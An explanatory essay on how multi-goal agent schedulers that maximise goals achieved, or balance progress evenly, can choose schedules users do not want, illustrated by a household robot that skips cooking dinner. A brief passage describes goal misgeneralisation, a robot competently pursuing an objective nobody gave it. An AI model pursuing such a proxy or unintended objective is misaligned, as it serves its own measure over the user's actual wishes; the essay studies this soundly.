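# Why agents that maximise the number of goals achieved can miss what the user wants

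## What an agent with several goals has to decide

A goal-directed agent is a computer program or robot that chooses its own actions to bring about something a user wants. A goal is a state of affairs the user has asked for, such as a clean floor or a booked flight. An agent with a single goal only has to work out how to achieve it. If the agent has several goals, it may not have enough time, money or fuel to achieve them all, and then it also has to decide which to pursue and which to leave.

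People settle such questions by their priorities, meaning how they rank the possible outcomes when goals compete. The ranking can include conditions ("only if it isn't raining") and deadlines. An agent settles the same questions by its objective, the quantity its designers built it to maximise. The objective matches the priorities if somebody has written them into the agent completely and correctly. More often the designer uses a proxy, which stands in for the priorities because it is easier to write down or measure. The number of goals achieved is a common proxy in research on agents, and an even pace of progress across all goals is another.

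### An hour before the guests arrive

Suppose a household robot has 60 minutes before guests arrive, and its user has asked for five things.

| Goal | Minutes needed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner cooked | 40 | 10 |
| Table set | 10 | 2 if dinner is cooked, otherwise 0 |
| Garden watered | 15 | 2 if the day is dry, 0 if it rains |
| Floor vacuumed | 20 | 2 |
| Post sorted | 10 | 1 |

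The robot's instructions contain the five goals and nothing from the last column. Doing everything would take 95 minutes, so something has to give.

The example makes a few simplifying assumptions. The robot works on one task at a time (dinner needs its attention for the full 40 minutes), it knows how long each task takes, and a half-finished task has no value. The user cares only about which tasks are finished when the doorbell rings, and the values of those tasks are added together. The last column therefore gives us a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the user prefers.

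### Beliefs, desires, intentions

Much of the research on agents with several goals uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, trace it to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as weighing conflicting considerations, given what an agent believes and wants. An agent that reasons this way first decides what to achieve and then works out how. Programmers turned the idea into software, and *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) still describes the design as among the major models in academia and industry.

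The program's beliefs are the information it stores about its surroundings and itself, and its desires are its goals. An intention is a commitment to achieving a particular goal, and a plan is a recipe for doing so, which the programmer usually supplies in advance. The program repeatedly takes in new events, updates its beliefs, picks plans for any new goals, and carries out one step of one intention.

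Researchers draw a goal and the plans for achieving it as a goal-plan tree. For the household robot, the goal "dinner cooked" is at the root. It has alternative plans, such as making a curry or a roast, and the robot needs only one. The curry plan has steps, and the robot must complete all of them: chop the vegetables, fry them, and reach the subgoal "rice ready", which has alternative plans of its own. Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2017), in *Progressing Intention Progression*, label the plans under a goal "OR" nodes and the steps under a plan "AND" nodes. Some versions of the tree also mark order. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for instance, uses one type of goal when the parts must be done in sequence and another when they can be done in any order.

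With five goals, the robot has five trees, each with a marker showing the robot's progress through it. On each pass through the loop, the robot must choose one marker to move forward, and if the next item in that tree is a subgoal, it must also choose a plan. Logan and colleagues define the task as finding a policy Π(T, S), where T is the set of trees and S is the set of markers. The policy must return one marker from S on each pass, such that no other policy achieves a higher value of an overall utility function U.

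The plan library and the state of the world determine nearly everything in that statement except U. Logan and colleagues leave U to the application and list quite different candidates: the most goals achieved, the most high-priority goals, the most goals by their deadlines, or the fairest interleaving. Their U is an objective in the sense used here, and the formalism does not ensure that it matches what a particular user wants.

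### Trajectories and what the agent measures

A trajectory is one complete course of action. Agents usually score trajectories indirectly, using a performance vector, which is a list of measured features such as which goals the agent achieved and when.

*Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents* (Dann, Thangarajah and Li, 2023) describes a scheduler that uses these vectors in Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in game-playing programs. The scheduler simulates many possible futures from the present state, choosing executable steps at random until nothing more can run. It computes a vector for each simulated trajectory, converts the vector to a score, and credits that score to every step along the way. It samples branches that have scored well more often, but still tries neglected ones. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent carries out the next step with the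 best average score and searches again from there.

In much of the earlier work that Dann and colleagues build on, the vector holds a 1 or a 0 for each top-level goal and the score is the sum of these values, so neither records when a goal was achieved. They give the example of a robot that can finish the dishes by 9:30 and the vacuuming by 10:30, or the vacuuming by 9:45 and the dishes by 10:15. A user who wants everything done soon prefers the second trajectory, because it ends 15 minutes earlier, but a user who needs clean plates for breakfast at 9:30 prefers the first. Both trajectories have the vector (1, 1), so no objective computed from that vector can distinguish them.

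### How goals conflict

An agent may not have enough of a resource to achieve all its goals. Winikoff (2011), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, gives a simple example of a Mars rover that has to carry out experiments at several sites. Some of its resources are reusable, like a communication channel, which the rover can use for one experiment after another. Fuel is consumable, and if the experiments together need more fuel than the tank holds, the rover should commit to only some of them. The household robot's time is consumable in the same way.

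Goals can also interfere with each other, when a step towards one undoes a condition that another depends on. Winikoff's rover drives to a site to take a sample. If it leaves to pursue a different goal before it has finished sampling, the trip is wasted. At home, the robot can dirty a hall it has just vacuumed by coming in from the wet garden, or sort the post on a table it has just laid.

Simple schedulers do little to stop goals from interfering with each other. Some popular BDI platforms take intentions in the order they arrived, or advance each by one step in turn. De Silva and colleagues point out that such methods can let an action in one intention destroy the precondition of an action in another. Better methods have existed since at least 2003, when Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff worked on detecting these clashes in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent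 Agents*. Winikoff's method attaches to each step the conditions that must hold while it runs. If another goal is about to break one of those conditions, the agent suspends that goal and resumes it once the conflict is over.

An agent can usually avoid this sort of interference by changing the order of its tasks. If the robot waters the garden before it vacuums, it can achieve both goals, and the user's priorities hardly matter. But no order will fit 95 minutes of work into 60, so a shortage forces the agent to give something up, and it has to rank outcomes to decide what. Some interference also forces this choice, because achieving one goal rules out another in any order. The household example assumes that the robot orders its chores sensibly, which leaves only the shortage of time.

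Even when its goals don't conflict, an agent has to combine them first and then plan for the combination. Working out the best behaviour for each goal separately and blending the results can fail. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese via a small blue one and the best route via a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

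### What a list of goals leaves open

A list of goals narrows the choice. The five household goals allow 32 combinations of finished tasks, including doing none, and 22 of these fit into an hour. Eighteen of those 22 are wasteful, because the robot would have time for at least one more task, which leaves four to choose from.

| Finished when the guests arrive | Minutes | Value, dry day | Value, rainy day |
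|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, table, post | 60 | 13 | 13 |
| Dinner, vacuuming | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Dinner, watering | 55 | 12 | 10 |
| Table, watering, vacuuming, post | 55 | 5 | 3 |

The list of goals gives no guidance for choosing between these four. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) shows why this is so in general. It defines something as a goal if any outcome that includes it is at least as good as the otherwise identical outcome without it. Under this definition, a set of goals ranks one outcome at least as high as another only if the first achieves every goal the second achieves and matches it in all other respects. Dinner with a laid table therefore ranks at least as high as dinner alone, but dinner with vacuuming and dinner with watering can't be compared, because each includes a goal the other lacks. Wellman and Doyle conclude that a definite choice also requires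 information about how strongly the user prefers each competing goal and how the goals interact.

Their definition also shows which conditions are mild and which are not. In the rain, wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one, but indoors it is worse. Because the preference reverses, "wearing a raincoat" is not a goal in its own right. No preference reverses in the household example. Setting the table without dinner, or watering in the rain, gains the user nothing, but the only harm is the minutes it takes, so all five items count as goals.

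A single goal can also mislead. Wellman and Doyle use a stock example from early planning research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are, and whether it slipped on a peel on the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas. A monkey that considers only the goal may do badly by its own preferences, and an analyst who judges it only by that goal would find no fault with its behaviour.

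Wellman and Doyle treat goals as a useful approximation to preferences, and do not argue that designers should abandon them. Goals reduce what a planner has to consider, organise its search, and give it a simple test for when to stop, whereas a full utility function can require a lot of computation. Problems arise when a designer fills the gaps in the approximation with whatever rule is convenient.

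### The cost of a proxy

Let *a* be the trajectory that scores highest on the proxy, among those the agent can actually carry out, and let *b* be the one the user ranks highest. With U now standing for the user's own utility function, the cost of the proxy is

U(*b*) − U(*a*).

The user's loss from the proxy is never negative, and it is zero whenever the trajectory the proxy ranks highest is also one of the user's favourites, even if the proxy ranks every other trajectory wrongly. A proxy can also be harmless because the robot doesn't have to choose between tasks. With 95 minutes, the robot could finish all five, and any proxy that rewards each of them would lead it to do so. The question is when the user values *a* and *b* differently, and by how much.

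Suppose a designer rewards the robot for minutes of completed work. Two of the schedules in the table fill the whole hour, so they tie. The user loses nothing if the robot chooses dinner, table and post, but the loss is 1 if it chooses dinner and vacuuming. When a proxy leaves ties, the loss depends on how the agent breaks them, so a designer who wants to be safe should look at the worst case.

A loss of 1 means little by itself. Abel and Ho recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that a person's preferences determine a utility function only up to its zero point and unit. Doubling every value in the household example leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the loss 2. Ratios of differences don't depend on the zero point or unit. The best schedule improves on doing nothing by 13, so choosing the vacuuming loses one thirteenth of the improvement the robot could have made, or about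 8 per cent.

### Lack of skill, and objectives nobody gave

An agent may also disappoint its user because it is bad at its job. A robot that aims at dinner, table and post, burns the sauce and has nothing to serve at the end of the hour was aiming at the right thing. If *c* is the trajectory the agent actually carries out, the user's total loss splits into two parts:

U(*b*) − U(*c*) = [U(*b*) − U(*a*)] + [U(*a*) − U(*c*)].

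The first bracket is the loss from using the proxy. The second comes from pursuing the proxy imperfectly, and it can be positive or negative, because an agent that falls short of a bad target may reach an outcome the user prefers. More computing power or better search narrows the gap in proxy score between *c* and *a*, but does not change the first bracket.

Experimenters can separate the effect of an agent's objective from that of its skill by holding skill fixed and changing only the objective. Dann and colleagues did this with synthetic tasks of ten goal-plan trees each. They ran a scheduler that maximised the number of goals achieved and had already outperformed several competitors at doing so. They then ran a version of the same scheduler that had direct access to a simulated user's scoring function and maximised that instead. The goal-counting version scored worse with the simulated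 user, and since both versions used the same search method, the difference came from the objective. When the simulated user's score depended on which goals were achieved, Dann and colleagues also had to impose a tight time limit, because otherwise both schedulers might have achieved every goal every time, leaving no difference to measure.

An agent can also fail by competently pursuing an objective that nobody gave it. For example, a robot that learned its behaviour from cases in which spotless kitchens and high marks went together might spend the hour polishing the oven door. Neither the user nor the designer asked for that; the robot learned it in training. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it needs different remedies because one must first find out what the agent is pursuing. In a BDI scheduler, by contrast, the designer wrote the objective into the code, where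 anyone can read it.

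## Counting the goals achieved

The simplest objective for an agent with several goals is the goal count, the sum of a performance vector that holds only a 1 or a 0 for each goal. If c_k is the entry for goal k, the goal count for n goals is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

and the agent looks for the trajectory with the largest sum.

### Searching for the highest count

The household robot could compare its 22 feasible combinations of chores. An agent with a dozen goal-plan trees has too many options to list, because it has to pick a plan for every subgoal and can interleave the steps in an enormous number of ways. In *SP-MCTS-based Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents* (2014), Yao, Logan and Thangarajah proposed using Monte Carlo tree search to sample these options. The search builds its own tree, separate from the goal-plan trees. Each node is a situation the agent could reach, and each branch out of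 it is a step the agent could take there.

A round of the search has four phases, beginning with selection. The scheduler starts from the present situation and moves down the tree, each time to the node with the highest value of a formula called UCB1, until it reaches a node it has not yet expanded. The formula is

s + c √(2 ln N / m),

where s is the average goal count of the simulations that have passed through the node, m is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of simulations so far, and c is a constant. The first term favours high counts and the second favours neglected steps. Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues (2020), in *Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling*, set c to √2 and found that doubling or halving it made little difference.

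In the expansion phase, the scheduler adds a new node for every step the agent could take next. It then picks one of the new nodes at random, simulates a random trajectory from there, and counts the goals achieved. Back-propagation adds this result to the running average of every node on the path back to the start. (The 2014 version kept the best count found through each node instead of the average.)

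The household robot example can be worked through by hand if each chore is a single step and the simulation chooses at random among the unfinished chores that still fit into the hour. If the robot cooks first, it has 20 minutes left. There is a 50% chance that it next does the table or the post, which leaves time for the other, so it achieves three goals. Otherwise it waters or vacuums and achieves two. Simulations that begin with dinner therefore average 2.5 goals, compared with 3.5 for those that begin with watering or vacuuming and about 3.67 for those that begin with the table or the post.

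Suppose that after 100 simulations the scheduler has tried the table first 30 times and dinner first only 4 times, with those averages. The table's UCB1 value is 3.67 + 0.78 = 4.45 and dinner's is 2.5 + 2.15 = 4.65, so the search tries dinner again. More tries won't get dinner into the chosen schedule, because no schedule that includes it achieves more than three goals, and the search will eventually find one without it that achieves four.

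### What these schedulers achieved

Tree search works very well for achieving a high number of goals. Yao, Logan and Thangarajah gave their scheduler 20 goals in each of 50 trials, and it achieved all 20 every time. However, these trials don't test whether the number of goals achieved is the right thing to maximise, because an agent that can achieve every goal never has to choose between them.

In the harder 2020 experiments, Dann and colleagues generated sets of 12 goal-plan trees with conflicts between them and gave six trees to each of two agents. When the agents were allies, two that took random steps achieved an average of 7.5 of the 12 goals between them, and two that worked through their goals in order of arrival achieved 9.4. Two copies of the new tree-search scheduler, each able to see the other's goal-plan trees, achieved 11.1. A single tree-search scheduler in charge of all 12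 trees achieved 11.28 but took 36 per cent more computing time than the pair.

A year later, in *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Black-Box Agents*, Dann, Yao and colleagues removed the assumption that each agent knows the other's program. One version of their scheduler assumed that the other agent would carry out its steps in the same order as it would, and a pair of agents using this version averaged 10.157 goals out of 12. A more flexible version allowed for any order that the steps' preconditions permit, and averaged 11.475, leaving 72 per cent fewer goals unachieved.

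All of these figures measure how well an agent maximises the number of goals achieved. They can't measure what a user loses when an agent does this, because a program generated the goals at random and nobody wanted any of them. An average of 11.475 means the agent left about half a goal undone per run, and the score does not show whether the missing goal was the dinner or the post.

### The household robot without dinner

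In the household example, only one set of four goals fits into the hour: table, watering, vacuuming and post. The counting robot therefore chooses it, and the user gets an outcome worth 5 on a dry day and 3 in the rain. Dinner, table and post would have been worth 13 in either weather, but the robot rejects that set because it contains only three goals. Counting goals leaves the user worse off by 8 on a dry day and 10 on a wet one, or 62 and 77 per cent of the improvement the robot could have made.

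The counting robot skips dinner at every time limit from 40 minutes, when dinner first becomes possible, up to 74. When tasks compete only for time, an agent achieves the most goals by doing the shortest tasks first, and dinner is the longest. With 75 minutes, the robot can achieve four goals by skipping either dinner or the vacuuming. The four goals that include dinner would be worth 15 on a dry day, but the counts are equal, so whether it makes dinner depends on how it breaks ties. Dinner is certain only with 95 minutes.

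The same holds for any consumable resource. A goal that needs a lot of time, money or fuel adds only 1 to the count, but uses up resources that could have achieved several less demanding goals. If users tend to accept demanding goals because they care about them, an agent that maximises the count will tend to drop the goals they care about most.

### What the count assumes

Yao and Logan, in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, describe a scheduler from 2016 that maximises the number of goals achieved and breaks ties by favouring even progress. "We implicitly assume that goals are of equal importance," they write in a footnote, adding that their method is easy to modify where some goals matter more. The 2020 scheduler already allows for this by multiplying each c_k by a payoff, which the experimenters set to 1 for an agent's own goals but could have set differently. With payoffs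 of 10 for dinner, 1 for the post and 2 for each of the others, the robot would score dinner, table and post at 13 and the four small chores at 7, and it would cook. But the modification is easy only if the programmer knows the payoffs, and the household robot's instructions don't include them.

Each achieved goal also adds 1 to the count regardless of the other goals or the circumstances. Laying the table adds 1 even if there is no dinner, and watering the garden adds 1 even in the rain. Goals can also be alternatives. Someone who means to travel once might ask an assistant to book seats on both the morning and afternoon trains, expecting one of them to be full. If the assistant books both, the count is 2 and the traveller has paid for a seat they won't use. Dann and colleagues tested a milder kind of dependence in 2023, using a simulated user whose weights for the goals changed with a three-valued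 condition such as the weather. The goal-counting scheduler again fell short of the one that knew the user's scoring function.

In the black-box experiments, a goal counts as achieved if and only if the agent completes every step of a plan for it. The household example assumes that unfinished tasks have no value, which favours this way of counting. Suppose instead that the floor consists of four rooms that take five minutes each to clean, and that the user values each clean room. A robot with 15 minutes left can clean three rooms, but that would add nothing to the count, so a robot that maximises the count has no reason to start. This all-or-nothing count also ignores how well a goal is achieved. Beans on toast and a roast both complete the goal "dinner cooked", so if time is short, the robot has a reason to prefer beans on toast.

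Finally, the count does not depend on when the agent achieves each goal, so the two schedules for dishes and vacuuming described earlier scored the same. Dann and colleagues also simulated a user who cared about the time each goal took. Their goal-counting scheduler rarely produced a good trajectory for this user even by luck, whereas with weighted goals it sometimes completed the heavily weighted ones by chance. A designer can write some timing into the goals themselves. Earlier schedulers handled goals to reach a state and, in some cases, goals to maintain one, such as keeping a battery above 10 per cent. In 2024, *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* introduced a method for goals that combine the two. An agent that counts such goals still scores each as 0 or 1, so a dinner one minute late scores the same as no dinner.

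### One goal or four

Before any of these assumptions apply, somebody has to decide what counts as one goal. Dann and colleagues, in their black-box paper, mention an agent whose goal is to do the household chores, with laundry, vacuuming and washing the dishes as subgoals. Schedulers count top-level goals, so this agent scores 1 for finishing all three chores but would score 3 if the user had listed them as separate goals.

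How the user splits the work into goals can decide what the agent does. Suppose the user lists dinner as four separate dishes, each of which takes ten minutes. The list now has eight goals, and the robot can achieve six of them in an hour only by cooking all four dishes, laying the table and sorting the post. This is the best schedule, and the counting robot now picks it. Suppose instead that the user writes "dinner cooked" and "house ready", where the second covers the other four chores. The robot has time for either goal but not both, so they tie at a count of 1. The user wants the same things in every version, and the work takes the same time.

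Splitting a goal into four parts has much the same effect as giving it a weight of 4, except that the agent can also get credit for finishing only some of the parts. Counting the goals achieved therefore weights them by how the list is worded, and the person who wrote the list may not have realised they were setting weights.

### The case for counting

Counting the goals achieved does have advantages. Anyone with the list can check the score, and two research groups can compare their schedulers without first agreeing on what a user would want. The agent only needs to ask the user for the goals. A designer who wants to weight the goals differently has to get the weights from somewhere, and bad weights might be worse than equal ones.

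Psychologists have studied that last possibility in detail. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares proper and improper linear models with each other and with human judges. A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each of several measurements by a weight and adding the results. A proper model uses the weights that best fit past data, while an improper one gets its weights in some other way, such as making them all equal. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, with the regression tested on cases not used to fit it.

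| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three data sets and beat regression in two of them. The exception is the data set with by far the most data, at 78 patients per score. This fits Dawes's explanation that regression weights are unstable and need about 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. Equal weights avoid this instability because they aren't estimated. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, went further, arguing that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the true weights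 are known.

Moderately wrong weights usually give nearly the same predictions as the best ones, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. The economist Tim Harford recently retold one of Dawes's cases (*The surprising power of simple predictions*, 2026), in which Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love.

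### From predicting to choosing

An agent with several goals is choosing, though, not predicting, and McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, showed that the case for equal weights is much weaker for choice than for prediction. The results for prediction rely on measurements that aren't negatively correlated. Students with high test scores tend to have high grades, for example, so it hardly matters how an admissions office weights the two. But someone choosing can first discard every option that another option beats or equals on all attributes. Any remaining option that is better on one attribute is worse on another, so the attributes are negatively correlated. McClelland calculated that if two attributes had a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights would account for only 12.4 per cent of the variance in the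 decision maker's evaluations.

The household robot example shows the same reversal. Across all 32 combinations of chores, feasible or not, the correlation between the goal count and the value to the user on a dry day is +0.66, so the count is quite a good rough predictor of how pleased the user will be with a random set of finished chores. But the robot chooses among the four schedules that waste no time, and for those the correlation is −0.80.

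One of Dawes's own examples was the Denver police's choice of new handgun ammunition in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the injuries it might cause. Two researchers suggested equal weights, and with ratings from ballistics experts they found a bullet that was better than the standard one in both respects. The city adopted it. McClelland reanalysed the data on 80 bullets and found that only three could be the best choice under any weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bullet chosen with equal weights scores 0.28 for stopping power and 0.86 for avoiding injury. For somebody whose true weights were 0.7 for stopping power and 0.3 for avoiding injury, that bullet gives only 65 per cent of the value of the best one. Denver had good reason to be pleased with the improvement, but finding a bullet better than the old one is much easier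 than finding the best of 80.

Conditional goals are a separate problem because they can break a condition that Dawes's argument requires, called conditional monotonicity. Each variable must relate to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others, and the full definition also requires that relationship to be independent of those values. The table breaks the independence requirement, since it is worth 2 with dinner and nothing without. The two train seats also break the same-direction requirement, because the second seat is useful if the agent doesn't have the first and a waste if it does. Dawes adds that weighting variables equally is nonsense unless they are first put on a common scale. Zeros and ones record only that the dinner and the post are both finished, so they don't put the user's gains from the two on a common scale.

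The defence of equal weights also depends on the alternative being poor, and users can often supply better weights with little effort. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, a 1998 simulation study, added random errors to its simulated decision makers' judgements of the weights. Weights based only on the order of importance still did substantially better than equal weights in every case it examined. McClelland reports a real example with 24 cars and 11 attributes. Equal weights chose a car that scored 59 on the Automobile Club of Southern California's scale, while weights based only on the ranking of the attributes chose the best car, which scored 68.

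A ranking isn't always enough when there are few goals and one matters far more than the rest. The household user would rank dinner first, the post last, and the other three goals tied in between. Ranked goals are commonly weighted by counting down, here from 5 to 1, which gives each of the three tied goals a 3. Dinner, the table and the post then score 9 in total and the four small chores score 10, so the robot still doesn't cook. Rank-order-centroid weights, which are the average of all the weights consistent with the ranking, fall more steeply, from about 0.46 for dinner to 0.17 for each of the tied goals and 0.04 for the post. With these weights, the set that includes dinner scores 0.66 and the four small chores score 0.54, so the robot cooks. The 1998 simulations also favoured the centroid method over the countdown.

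Counting does better where some option comes close to satisfying every wish at once. In McClelland's mildest trade-offs between two attributes, using equal weights never lost more than about 8 per cent of the achievable value. Counting also suits goals that are alike. Yao and Logan tested their scheduler partly on a lift that has to take passengers to their floors. Delivering one passenger is worth about as much as delivering another, the value of one trip doesn't depend on the others, and nobody benefits from being taken halfway.

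## Balancing progress between goals

Two schedules often achieve the same number of goals, and an agent that only counts goals has no reason to choose one over the other. Yao and Logan break these ties with a measure they call fairness. It depends on each achieved goal's elapsed time, which runs from when the agent adopts the goal to when it achieves it. For n achieved goals with elapsed times r₁ to rₙ and average r̄, the variance is

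v = [(r₁ − r̄)² + (r₂ − r̄)² + … + (rₙ − r̄)²] / n,

and fairness is 1/v. The more alike the elapsed times, the fairer the schedule.

Achieving an extra goal always outweighs fairness, so a schedule that achieves six goals at very uneven times ranks above one that achieves five at almost the same time. If the agent's surroundings change quickly, fairness drops to third, after the number of goals achieved and a measure of how easily a change could leave a goal without a usable plan.

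Yao and Logan want an even pace because it makes response times more predictable for users and other agents. Merten and Muller (1972), in *Variance Minimization in Single Machine Sequencing Problems*, had already studied how to order jobs on one machine so that their times vary as little as possible. According to Hall and Kubiak (1991), in *Proof of a conjecture of Schrage about the completion time variance problem*, Merten and Muller had in mind computer files organised to give users uniform response times.

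### The dishes and the vacuuming

As an example of how the measure works, suppose the robot described earlier, which can finish the dishes and the vacuuming in two ways, adopts both goals at the same time.

| Schedule | Dishes finished | Vacuuming finished | Average | Variance (square minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9:30 | 10:30 | 10:00 | 900 |
| L | 10:15 | 9:45 | 10:00 | 225 |

Each chore finishes 30 minutes from the average in K and 15 minutes from it in L, so the squared distances are 900 and 225. Both schedules achieve two goals, so the robot picks L because it is fairer, even for the user who needs the dishes by 9:30. Dann and colleagues criticise fair interleaving because it doesn't allow for a user who wants one goal put ahead of another.

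The choice also depends on which time the designer measures. If the robot starts at 9:00 and does one chore after the other, the vacuuming starts after a 30-minute wait in K, and the dishes start after a 45-minute wait in L. The variance of the waiting times is 225 in K and about 506 in L, so a designer who wanted to even out the waits would choose K. Merten and Muller showed that the order of jobs that minimises the variance of elapsed times is generally the reverse of the order that minimises the variance of waiting times.

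Fairness also doesn't protect a goal that the agent drops, because v covers only the goals the agent achieves. The household robot still doesn't cook dinner when it has an hour. When it has 75 minutes, it can achieve four goals by skipping either dinner or the vacuuming, so fairness is the tie-breaker. Hall and Kubiak cite a proof by Schrage that, for jobs done one at a time, the variance of the finishing times is lowest only if the longest job goes first. The robot would therefore start with dinner or the vacuuming, whichever it kept, and then do the same three small chores. A longer first chore delays all four finishing times equally without spreading them out, so both options have a variance of about 167 and the tie remains, although the user would much rather have the dinner.

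### How the scheduler performed

Yao and Logan tested their scheduler against several others. Two were the simple methods mentioned earlier: finishing goals in order of arrival (first in, first out) and advancing each in turn (round robin). A third uses summary information about each goal's possible effects to hold back goals that would undo a condition another goal needs. A fourth, designed for changing environments, advances the goal most likely to lose its last usable plan.

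Each of the synthetic tests used 50 sets of ten goal-plan trees. The trees in a set shared 20 true-or-false facts about the world, so a step towards one goal could easily block another. In some tests only the agent changed these facts, and in others the facts also changed at random. The experimenters then simulated a lift in a ten-floor building, with each passenger's request as a goal. The table gives the average number of goals achieved out of ten, with any reported variance in brackets.

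| Scheduler | Static world, two plans per goal | Static world, mostly one plan per goal | Changing world, two plans per goal | Lift, ten requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 10 (1,856) | 7.36 | 3.28 | 10 (123) |
| Round robin | 2.82 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Summary information | 9.72 (373) | 8.52 (489) | – | 10 (33) |
| Most vulnerable goal first | – | – | 8.56 (97) | – |
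| Yao and Logan | 10 (19) | 10 (28) | 9.08 (95) | 10 (28) |

Round robin, which gives every goal equal attention, achieved the fewest goals in every test because the goals kept interfering with each other. Yao and Logan's scheduler achieved the most goals or tied for the most. In the static synthetic tests, its variance was far lower than its rivals'. In the changing world, where fairness came third in its ranking, its variance was about the same as that of the rival that puts the most vulnerable goal first. The table shows the version of that rival that reconsiders its choice at every subgoal. Another version, which sticks with one goal until it is finished or blocked, had a variance of 1,962. When lift requests arrived over time, the scheduler's variance ranged from 1 to 21, compared with 14 to 102 for first in, first out.

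### Even because late

The variance of 1,856 comes from completing the goals one by one. Every goal in that test takes 15 steps, so the goals finish at steps 15, 30, 45 and so on up to 150, with an average of 82.5. The lowest possible variance is 8.25, and to reach it the agent must hold back the final step of every goal and finish all ten between steps 141 and 150. Nine of the goals then finish later than under first in, first out, and the tenth finishes at the same time.

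Yao and Logan's scheduler came close to this. With the last goal finishing at step 150, a variance of 19 is possible only if the average finishing time is about 137 or later. The household robot could do something similar by leaving one plate in the sink until it had almost finished vacuuming. If it finished the dishes at 10:29 and the vacuuming at 10:30, the variance would be 0.25, and this schedule would rank above both K and L on fairness, even though both chores finish later than in L.

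Philosophers have debated a similar problem in the ethics of equality. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) argues that people who think inequality is bad in itself must accept that a misfortune is in one way good if it brings the better off down to everyone else's level, even though it benefits nobody. He calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Egalitarians can reply that they also care how well off people are, and that this concern can outweigh the gain in equality. Yao and Logan's objective includes no similar concern that could outweigh a gain in equality, because an achieved goal adds 1 to the count however late it is achieved.

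A designer could add a preference for early finishes. *Simultaneous Minimization of Mean and Variation of Flow Time and Waiting Time* is about finding schedules whose completion times have both a low average and a low variation. This would rule out leaving the plate in the sink, but it wouldn't help the user who needs the dishes by 9:30. K and L have the same average, so the robot would still pick L.

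### Goals and the people behind them

*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) sets out and extends John Broome's theory of fairness. On this theory, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and a claim is a duty owed to a particular person. A goal such as a vacuumed floor has no claims, but the word "fairness" suggests that somebody has been wronged if one goal gets ahead of another. If the robot does the dishes first, only the user could have a complaint, and the user may have wanted the dishes done first.

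Wintein and Heilmann give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 is fair, since each gets half of what he is owed. But Broome's fairness is purely comparative, so paying them 5 and 15 is equally fair, even though Romeo keeps the other 20. Broome thinks there are other moral reasons to pay the full 40. Wintein and Heilmann prefer to make this part of fairness, by adding a requirement to satisfy such claims as far as possible, which takes priority over proportionality. Like Broome's theory, a measure based only on variance just compares the goals with each other, so it ranks ten goals achieved late as highly as ten achieved early if their times are equally spread.

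Goals can, however, stand for different people. Each goal in the lift test is somebody waiting to reach a floor, and neglecting the goal means neglecting that person. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) imagine a delivery company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. Service gets worse in some places, and when the engineers give those places more weight, the agent neglects others instead. Fairness between people can also depend on the past. An agent that buys dessert for a household should consider who got their favourite last week, which the variance of today's elapsed times can't show.

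Even between people, fairness doesn't require jobs to finish together. Friedman and Henderson (2003), in *Fairness and efficiency in web server protocols*, designed a rule under which no job finishes later than it would if the server divided its time evenly between all jobs. The server works on whichever job would have finished first under even sharing. If ten 15-step jobs arrive together, it completes them one by one, at steps 15, 30 and so on up to 150. The owners could draw lots for places in the queue, but finishing times would be less predictable. Before the draw, an owner would know only that the job will finish somewhere between step 15 and step 150, whereas the lowest-variance schedule finishes every job in the last ten steps.

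### The worst-off goal and the product

Other balancing rules depend on how far each goal has progressed. One maximises the progress of the least advanced goal, and another maximises the product of the goals' progress. Fan and colleagues treat both as ways to be fair to several users, though they note that the quantities being balanced could also be different criteria, such as cost and time.

Suppose a robot has an afternoon to clean windows and polish shoes, and can choose between four schedules.

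| Schedule | Windows | Pairs of shoes | Sum | Smaller number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Q | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Maximising the sum of the progress on each goal leads to option P, maximising the product leads to Q, and maximising progress on the goal that is furthest behind leads to R. Minimising the variance in progress between the goals wouldn't distinguish R from S, although R is better for both goals. The other three rules all rank R above S.

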